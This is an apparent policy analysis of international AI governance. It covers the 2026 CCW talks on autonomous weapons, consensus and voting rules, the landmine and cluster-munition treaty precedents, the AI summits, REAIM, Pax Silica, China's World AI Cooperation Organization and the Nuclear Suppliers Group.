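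The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on a legally binding protocol and finish them by 2028. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto. By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had announced that *98 States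 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The fullest account of the bargaining that followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the article's judgements are partisan. Its record of the successive drafts is more valuable:

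| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear mandate for a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Every important word now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | New rules become optional |
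| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | Legal force no longer assured |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation and no mention of prohibitions |

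The term "framework protocol" puzzled the delegates because the CCW is already a framework. The last two changes addressed Russian objections to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic, and negotiators do often claim to lack the authority to concede so that they can't be talked into it.

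Russia was the most visible opponent but not the only one. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. Under the consensus rule, reluctant states can stay quiet while another state blocks. If Russia had given way, one of these governments might have had to object openly, or might have found that it could accept the text.

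The treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times.

The expert group will now meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. This is some progress, because the group's 2023 mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument. But a single state can still object to the text, and then to making it binding.

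Reactions depended mostly on what people had hoped for. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a binding deal this year, according to ABC News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that humanitarian groups warned that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. Their argument is the stronger one on timing, because two more years is a long time for weapons that armies are already testing in combat, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

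### Why the United States and Russia object, and what consensus buys

Russia says existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Both positions have some merit, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a treaty drafted now could define autonomy in a way that no longer makes sense in five years.

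Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. For example, commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, but the law is not explicit about whether a person must do this for each target or may approve a whole category of targets for the day. Voluntary guidelines could answer this question, but they would not be binding.

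Both powers also want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to ABC News. This probably explains much of their resistance, but it doesn't make their legal arguments wrong.

The best defence of the consensus rule is that it keeps these governments in the talks. American behaviour in 2026 fits this. The United States sent a delegation to the CCW, where it had a veto, but did not attend the June exchanges, which could lead to a process where it would not have one.

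Consensus has also produced law that the major powers accepted. In 1995 the CCW parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined it. But no army depended on blinding lasers, whereas Russian and Ukrainian forces are relying more on autonomy every month. Taking part in the talks also allowed American and Russian lawyers to remove the safeguards in September. The consensus rule is worth such losses if the reluctant states would accept at least a modest limit. If they would accept none, attending mainly lets them control what everyone else can adopt.

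### What happens when states vote

In the General Assembly, by contrast, Russia had no veto. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, behind the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons. But the resolution is a recommendation, and the Assembly has been reluctant to take the subject away from the CCW in Geneva. Austria sponsored a resolution in 2025 that called on the CCW parties to complete their work, even though a single state can block agreement there. It created no new process, although the large majority behind it could have started its own talks.

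The Assembly has gone a little further on military AI in general, which includes software that sorts intelligence or advises commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution that led to the June exchanges. The United States voted against it, arguing that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty.

At the exchanges, most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many suggested an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Several wanted it to focus on practical subjects such as confidence-building measures and the design of responsible systems. Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it attended and submitted a paper. It proposed moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, a proposal Just Security calls mischievous. The commission works by consensus, and an American objection had already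 kept it from meeting formally that year.

Timing was also a problem for the sponsors, because the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, met in October, a month before the CCW conference. The committee could start a new process on military AI without knowing whether the expert group would continue, or it could wait and lose momentum. The expert group now has work until 2028, so any new working group will overlap with it for at least part of that time. The two will need a clear division of labour. For example, the CCW could cover weapons that select targets, and the UN group could cover AI advice to commanders and incident notification.

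Some majorities also carry much more weight than others. In November, the Second Committee approved the Russian draft on civilian AI with 79 votes in favor, or 41% of UN members, and 57 against. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, said its supporters wanted a digital future without dictation by a few countries and corporations.

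Many of the objections concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before the substantive discussion took place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure, and Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

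Days earlier in Geneva, Russia had been defending the right of a single state to block all the others, and Ireland had been among the states frustrated by this. In New York, Russia won a majority vote against Ireland's side. Governments seem to judge decision rules largely by whether the rules help them at the time.

### Staying and accepting less

When a state blocks a rule, a government that wants the rule can stay in the forum and weaken the text. The treaty's supporters did this in Geneva. This makes sense if the blocking state is essential to the agreement and may accept more later, once its technology, its leaders or the war it is fighting has changed.

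Each round risks starting from the last compromise. Russia removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate in 2026, so in 2028 it can argue that prohibitions fall outside what states agreed to discuss. Supporters of the stronger draft can limit the damage by publishing it as their common position, improving it between sessions, and saying now what they will do if the expert group has no serious text by the end of 2027. This deadline will only influence states that fear the alternative. Russia may be content with no rules, but Britain, Japan and South Korea might rather help write a treaty than have others write one without them.

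### Changing the rule

The CCW parties could decide to vote, but under their current practice they would need consensus to do it. The rule protects itself.

A chair can instead declare that consensus exists despite an objection. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia this way at the Cancún climate conference in 2010, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. The conference applauded, and the decisions stood. Two years later in Doha, the chair declared decisions adopted over Russian objections. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine responded in June 2013 by blocking the agenda of one of the climate treaty's negotiating bodies, which lost its entire two-week session. Overruling an isolated state may work once if that state can't easily retaliate, but it would be reckless to overrule Russia or the United States in talks about their weapons.

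Narrower changes are more promising. States could keep consensus for the final text but vote on agendas and observers, so that no government could block substantive work over procedure. They could also decide by a two-thirds vote if they don't reach consensus within a fixed period. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a rule like this for tightening its existing controls, and the result binds every party. Negotiators of a new AI agreement should settle such a rule at the start, before any government knows which votes it will lose. The rule is particularly useful for technical definitions, which will need frequent revision.

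### Taking the text to the General Assembly

States have twice got a blocked arms treaty adopted by moving it to the UN General Assembly. In 1996 India prevented the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva, from adopting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it came into force the following year.

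The move overcame the veto but did not bring in the missing states. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and India is one of them, so India could still block it after the vote. The Arms Trade Treaty needed only 50 ratifications from any states. It has been in force since 2014 without Russia or the United States, which signed but never ratified it. An AI agreement that required ratification by named states would give each of them a veto again. That may be the right choice for a limit on training, where one missing developer could defeat the limit, but it would be a mistake for a weapons treaty that does some good with partial membership.

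In both cases the diplomats already had a finished text, so the Assembly only had to vote. No such text exists for autonomous weapons, and the September report lost many of the clauses that supporters wanted. Supporters could spend the next two years drafting a complete protocol inside the expert group, with military lawyers testing it. If one state then blocked it in 2028, they could take it to the Assembly in New York within days. Alternatively, the Assembly could open its own negotiation, which would take longer but could start now and run under voting rules from the first day.

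### Leaving with the willing: landmines and cluster munitions

Løvold's article concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. The two precedents campaigners have in mind both began with a failure in the CCW.

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in the CCW | A 1996 revision restricted mines but did not ban them | The 2006 review conference refused to start talks on a binding agreement |
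| Government that launched the new process | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, February 2007 |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| States that signed at the opening ceremony | 122 | 94 |
| Major powers that have not joined | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Withdrawals since 2025 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

In October 1996 Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that favoured a ban on anti-personnel mines. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria supplied the draft, and campaigners took part in the meetings. Governments joined the process by endorsing its aim, so opponents could watch but had no veto.

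The United States joined the final negotiation in Oslo and asked for changes, including an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban applied to the United States. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The other states refused the main American demands, and the United States did not sign. The text took 11 months to complete, and the cluster munitions treaty took 15. The CCW has been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade and has no treaty text.

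The landmine treaty grew to more than 160 parties, which have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also influenced some governments that did not join. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States used hardly any for decades, even though its policy kept changing. The smaller cluster munitions treaty had a weaker but still noticeable effect. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing falling orders and the political climate.

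Neither treaty had much influence on states fighting a major war. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the landmine treaty. The stigma seems to have worked best on governments that could manage without these weapons.

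The withdrawals follow the same pattern. All five countries that left the landmine treaty border Russia, which never joined, and they said its threat to the region had made mines necessary for defence. Their departures took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. The landmine treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal during a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead, a step the treaty does not provide for. About 160 states remain, and most of them have no such neighbour. But a treaty that leaves out one side of a military rivalry is likely to lose members on the other side when the rivalry becomes dangerous.

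Autonomous weapons are a harder subject than mines. Drones that find their own targets have great military value, especially when jamming cuts the link to the operator. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. Victims and investigators may also be unable to tell whether the drone used in an attack was autonomous, whereas the campaign against mines depended heavily on visible injuries that nobody could blame on anything else.

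A treaty among willing states could still be useful if its sponsors set realistic aims. It could ban a narrow class of weapons, such as systems that select human targets without human supervision, and forbid members to export them. It could also settle a definition of human control that military lawyers and arms buyers in other states might borrow. It would not restrain the United States, Russia or Israel for years, if ever, and the states most eager to join would probably be those with the least to give up.

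Leaving a forum can also make it harder to reach a later deal with the major powers. In 2011 the CCW parties considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States and other large producers supported it. Some 50 states, most of them committed to the stronger treaty, refused because they thought a weaker rule would legitimise newer cluster munitions. They may have been right, but they used the same veto that had led them to leave the CCW talks, and the producers remained under no new limit.

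### Forum shopping and tired delegations

Canada's move to Ottawa was forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the forum whose members and rules favour the result one wants. Russia's suggestion of the Disarmament Commission was also forum shopping, but for the opposite purpose. The practice can let a majority leave a deadlocked forum, but it can also let a reluctant government delay by always insisting that the discussion belongs somewhere else.

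Holding talks in several forums tends to favour governments with large staffs. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that overlapping institutions can strengthen the powerful, because following many sets of rules takes lawyers and money. The September session in Geneva showed that the same problem can arise within a single forum. A country with two diplomats can't check amendments from ten lawyers in an afternoon, especially if another meeting on military AI is taking place nearby.

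The CCW, the General Assembly and REAIM all now discuss military AI, and the UN has a separate dialogue on civilian AI. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", since the UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space as well. Suppose a small mission has two people for all its disarmament work, and each AI forum needs four weeks a year for preparation and meetings. Four forums would take 16 weeks, about a third of one person's working year, leaving less time for work on nuclear and chemical weapons.

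In November, Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second session of the Global Dialogue. Even when a forum is open to 193 states, most of the speakers may come from those that can afford to send someone. That weakens the forum's claim to legitimacy, which was the reason for making it universal.

Organisers can help small delegations take part fairly cheaply. They can hold related meetings back to back in one city, as in June 2026, when the UN's disarmament research institute held a two-day conference on AI and security straight after the exchanges. They can also pay for travel and interpretation, and give regional groups a shared legal adviser. Banning new amendments in the last 24 hours before a decision would help more than any of these, because small delegations would have time to get advice from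 their capitals.

Anyone proposing a new forum should also have to name the meeting it will replace and the states that will behave differently because of the move. If the states that matter will not join, the sponsors may still want a treaty among themselves, but they should design it for the members it will have. If those states would join only in exchange for a veto, the new forum will probably deadlock like the old one, and small missions will have one more meeting to attend.

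## Groups with selected members

When a veto blocks a text in a universal forum, organisers can invite only the states they think they need, instead of falling back on talks between two governments. A scheme for tracking AI chips, for example, would need the United States and Taiwan, and also the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply machines, materials and memory. The United States and China could not run such a scheme alone, but most other countries could join after it was written.

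The drawback is that the organisers have to choose which states to invite, and those left out may take offence. A state left out of a meeting of thirty knows that the organisers considered it and decided against it, whereas no state takes offence at being left out of a meeting between two governments.

### Three ways to choose members

Organisers who select by capability invite states that can build the technology or keep it from others. This brings rivals together, so the meetings are difficult, but the participants control much of what they are discussing. Selecting by capability also offends states that expect to suffer from AI without ever building a leading model, and it requires a threshold, which nobody has agreed on. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin School, lists computing power, followed by a question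 mark, as a possible entry test for the AI summits.

A group that selects by shared values, such as the G7, can agree on wording quickly and share sensitive information more easily. But it offends the states it implicitly calls untrustworthy, which are often the ones whose behaviour most worries its members. Such a group's description of itself can also be misleading. Pax Silica describes its members as trusted partners, and they include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well as Japan and Germany, so they mainly share a willingness to work with Washington.

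The third method is to publish a commitment and admit any state that accepts it. This causes the least offence, although states that did not help draft the text may still resent it. The method's weakness is that the easiest states to recruit are those with little to change. For example, Iceland, which has no army, endorsed the American declaration on responsible military use of AI, but China and Russia did not.

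### The AI summits

Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, included China despite objections from members of his own party. Every participant signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. For the second day, Britain switched from selecting by capability to selecting largely by trust, and a smaller group of leaders met without China and agreed a separate statement on safety testing.

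The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept the format and most of the participants. The ministers' statement went further, promising work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign this time, although the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the companies' own safety commitments there.

France then invited far more states to Paris in February 2025. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reports participants from more than 100 countries, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed the statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign. A British spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Britain also complained that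 the statement included too little about national security.

About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The declaration had 88 endorsements at first, including some from international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91, as ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. These three countries had no opportunity to change the text.

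The New Delhi declaration had more endorsements than the Paris one, and its endorsers included the United States and Britain, which had not endorsed the Paris text. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the declaration's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The United States could accept these even though its delegate told the summit that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

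The growth of the summits is only one possible reason their texts became weaker. Each host also changed the subject, from safety at Bletchley to inclusion in Paris and adoption in New Delhi, and the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but they do show that a host can gain signatures, even from the largest powers, by asking them to commit to less.

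### Military AI: REAIM and the Political Declaration

The summit declarations cover only civilian AI. The closest equivalent for military AI is the REAIM series, which the Netherlands started in 2023 partly to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to bring in companies and researchers, according to Just Security.

About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first REAIM text in The Hague. About 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China was one of roughly 30 that attended without endorsing it. Only 35 of 85 governments endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China did. The third text was still voluntary, but it contained 20 principles on matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute observed at the time that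 some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

The change of government in the US explains one missing signature, and perhaps a few more if allies followed its lead, but probably not a drop of about 25.

The United States announced its own Political Declaration on military AI at the Hague summit in 2023. After consulting other governments, it relaunched the declaration that November with ten measures and without an earlier sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Potential members thus influenced the text before they joined, and the 58 states that had joined by late 2024 endorsed the same ten measures. Washington still suspended its work on the declaration, which shows that a group with a single sponsor is vulnerable to an election in the sponsor's country.

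| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study of the risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Wider access to AI, through voluntary initiatives |
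| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes | Responsible military use, in general terms |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No | Broad principles, including human control of nuclear weapons |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 countries | No | No | 20 more concrete principles |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Yes, as sponsor | No | Ten measures on testing, training and legal review |

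China signed the four vaguest of these texts and none of the others. But the REAIM text from Seoul, which China did not sign, included human control of nuclear weapons, and Xi accepted that principle in his statement with Biden two months later. China may have objected to something else in the document. It may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, as an equal, instead of joining a list that other governments had started. In that case, softer wording would not have persuaded China to sign, and the organisers would have done better to invite it to help draft the text.

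Just Security suggests that the fourth REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, could give Global South countries better access to the companies and researchers developing AI. This aim is realistic even if neither leading power signs anything.

### The G7 and the testing network

The G7 has the most settled membership of these groups, and it usually involves other states without making them members. In 2023 its members wrote the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In May 2024 they launched a "Friends Group" of 49 supporting countries and regions, which could endorse the code but had not written it.

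At Évian in June 2026 the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for children. Tanner and colleagues attribute none of the wording to the partner countries or technology executives that France had invited. The group's fixed membership didn't keep the leaders' attention on its earlier work. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although ministers had updated its reporting framework a month earlier.

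The network of AI safety institutes is narrower and more technical. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with no change in membership. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its own name, and Brookings reported in March 2026 that the institute was still active in the network.

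The members have run joint tests of AI models, including tests in several languages. They don't need a diplomatic text for this because an institute can take part in an experiment without committing its government to a policy. China is the obvious omission from the network. In principle, members qualify by having a public body that tests advanced AI, and China launched a counterpart to the institutes in February 2025. If the network continues to leave it out, membership actually depends on trust. That criterion would be defensible for work on dangerous capabilities, but much less so for agreeing how to score tests in languages such as Swahili.

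### The Oxford Martin memo

Velasco and colleagues published their memo in January 2025, a month before Paris. Its contributors included Chinese researchers and people who had helped to organise earlier summits. They set out four ways to select participants:

| Option | Benefits and risks, according to the memo | Closest example since |
|---|---|---|
| The host chooses | Quick decisions and a tailored agenda, but uneven attendance and suspicion of favouritism | Paris |
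| Fixed members who meet set criteria | Continuity and stronger commitments, but a few powers may dominate, and the criteria are hard to agree | The network of testing institutes |
| A core group plus guests | Continuity with some flexibility, but possible tension between the core and the guests | The G7 at Évian |
| Open to all | Broad legitimacy, but slow decisions and weaker results | The UN Global Dialogue |

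The memo recommends splitting the summits in two. A core group would handle the governance of advanced AI, and a wider set of countries would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The memo calls these Track 1 and Track 2, but not in the usual diplomatic sense, since governments would take part in both. The core group would set its own agenda under a multiyear plan, and the host would set the agenda for the wider meeting.

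The authors' main worry was that the series could lose its focus on advanced AI if each host chose the subject, and this later happened. They also warned that a large, open summit risked producing a diluted text, which fairly describes the outcome in New Delhi.

Their remedy would have solved only part of the problem, because a permanent seat would not have guaranteed a signature. The 16 possible core members they proposed included the United States, Britain and China, the three countries that refused to sign at Paris or Seoul. A core group could still have kept severe risks on the agenda in Paris and New Delhi, even without a joint declaration. The summits would probably have benefited more from a fixed agenda than from a fixed membership.

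The proposed list also shows how hard it is to apply criteria fairly. The EU and five of its member states hold six of the 16 places, and no African or Latin American country holds any. Kenya is missing, although it attended Bletchley and belongs to the testing network. The memo's rules for hosts also conflict, because it favours neutral venues but would let only core members bid. Switzerland, which is neutral and will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, is not on the list.

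### Leaving Russia out

Russia complained that REAIM offered ready-made solutions and insisted that any replacement operate by consensus, be inclusive and involve all the major powers. These conditions would give Russia a veto and, while the United States stays away, a reason to call any forum inadequate.

REAIM's organisers had a reasonable case in 2023 for excluding Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. Russian delegates could have turned a meeting about responsible use into an argument about the war, and several governments might have refused to attend with them. But Russia has used AI-assisted weapons in combat on a larger scale than almost any REAIM member, and rules it had no part in writing are unlikely to affect how it fights. Agreement was also not easy without Russia, as endorsements fell sharply at the third summit.

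Kenya could invite written comments on the draft for Nairobi from every state, including Russia, and publish them. Ukraine would not have to share a room with Russian officials, and the complaint that a small group had decided everything in advance would be much weaker. Russia might ignore the offer or use it to delay, so the hosts should set a deadline and keep to it.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

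A state that cannot enter one group can help to start another, and the United States and China are both now recruiting members. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). India joined in February 2026 on the sidelines of the AI summit it hosted. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories by summer, and ITIF counts 25.

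Its members have signed texts of different strengths. In June, 35 countries signed a statement favouring AI growth and investment. The 24 or 25 members had accepted the founding declaration on secure supply chains. On 15 November, only ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as a plan to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer, with five working groups and no binding duties.

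*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten countries that signed as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, which joined Pax Silica in June, was not among them, although the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States may have started with the countries that joined early, but Dutch participation matters more to a declaration on protecting chip technology than most of the signatories' does.

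The State Department said Pax Silica "is not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. The State Department's position is hard to reconcile with an agreement about keeping technology from unauthorised recipients, since China is plainly the main one. Friendly states have complaints too. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes criticism that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, though he considers it well placed to coordinate its members.

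China proposed its alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The agreement places the headquarters in Shanghai and includes a promise to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's attendance at the ceremony gave the body some of the legitimacy that a selected group usually lacks.

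This organisation appears to select members by their willingness to join a Chinese-led project. Many of them have little influence elsewhere. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states take part continuously in the main international work on AI governance. A founding seat in Shanghai is worth having for a government outside that group, even if the organisation never restricts any AI models.

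Some countries work with both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and the Chinese-led organisation three weeks later. Brazil was a guest of the G7 in June and helped found the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai in July. Such countries can benefit from both sides, and they could carry a technical proposal, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents, from one group to the other, though they cannot make the United States or China accept it. The rivalry will become more dangerous if each group adopts its own testing methods and refuses to recognise the other's results, because American and Chinese officials could then examine the same model without a common measure of the risk.

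### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group widened

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting states responded by meeting privately in London the following year: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They chose one another by capability, and they included the Soviet Union, the main rival of most of the group, because buyers could have evaded an embargo that it did not join. Both superpowers also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

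The group had 15 members when it published its export guidelines in 1978. The guidelines were voluntary, but members applied them through their own export laws. The group then held no plenary meeting until 1991, when inspectors were discovering how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for a secret nuclear programme. In 1992 the group, by then larger, added controls on equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses and required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. It now has 48 members.

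The suppliers widened their group and strengthened its rules, which REAIM has not managed. It helped that they had a shared and embarrassing failure over Iraq to learn from, and that most of the new restrictions fell on customers. By contrast, the 20 REAIM principles would restrain the members' own armed forces.

States that joined later had to accept rules that others had written, sometimes with them as the target. Argentina and Brazil had long seen the suppliers as a cartel of rich countries, but they joined in the 1990s after opening their nuclear sites to international inspection. China joined in 2004 and went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement from before it joined allowed this. Other members disagreed, but there was no court to settle the dispute.

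The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export restriction in 2008, under heavy American pressure, and India promised to follow the group's guidelines. India applied to join in 2016, but the group decides by consensus, and China has blocked it, insisting that new members belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India therefore follows rules it cannot help change. Pakistan, which also applied in 2016, resents India's exemption and would face an Indian veto if India joined first.

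An AI chip group could avoid some of this by publishing its entry conditions at the start and admitting new members by a two-thirds vote. It should also list a state's existing contracts when that state joins, so that old agreements don't surface later. It should review the technical rules every two years, with new members participating fully. These terms would be easiest to agree on now, while most potential members don't yet know whether they will be in the group.

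China would be hard to include. The Soviet Union joined the 1975 talks among nuclear suppliers because it was a supplier and wanted the same result as the others. China is a major supplier of the rare earths and other minerals that Pax Silica wants to secure, but it is also the target of American chip controls, so it has no reason to help enforce them. A group with a narrower purpose, such as keeping the most capable models away from terrorists, could include both China and the United States from its first meeting.

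## Which people and organisations to bring in

The United States and China could agree to keep the most capable AI models away from terrorists. But companies store those models, intelligence agencies watch the terrorists, and biologists know which answers from a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The ambassadors who sign the agreement may know little about this work and control none of it. Each government therefore has to decide whom to send to the talks, whom to consult and whom to leave out.

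### Four questions to ask of each candidate

Organisers can ask the same four questions about any person or organisation:

- Can they commit their side?
- Do they know something the talks need?
- Must they carry out the result?
- Could they wreck it if organisers leave them out?

One "yes" is reason enough to involve someone, but not always to give them a seat at the talks. People who can commit a government should have a seat. Those with special knowledge can often answer questions in writing or meet the other side's experts separately. Those who must carry out a deal should read the draft before anyone signs it, because they are the most likely to notice unworkable terms.

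Suppose two governments want developers to check the identity of anyone who wants a model to answer biology questions without restrictions. A political envoy can promise this, but a biologist has to judge which requests are dangerous, and a company has to run the checks. A commerce ministry that thinks the rule will hurt exports could delay it for years. If only envoys and diplomats meet, they may produce a rule that covers the wrong requests and that nobody enforces.

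The question of who could wreck an agreement is easy to abuse, because giving a seat to everyone who threatens trouble will encourage more threats. Organisers should ask what a candidate could actually do, such as block ratification, withhold data or keep selling a banned product. A group that can only complain may still deserve a hearing on grounds of fairness.

| Candidate | Commit their side? | Needed knowledge | Carry out the result? | Wreck it? | Main benefit | Main risk |
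|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political envoys | Yes, if the leader backs them | What the leader will accept | Partly | Yes | Quick decisions | Promises that prove unworkable |
| Diplomats | Within their instructions | The other government; treaty language | Partly | Seldom | A text both sides read the same way | Wording with no technical content |
| Military officers | On operations, under orders | How forces use AI in practice | Yes, for weapons and hotlines | Yes | Rules that work in a crisis | Secrecy and worst-case assumptions |
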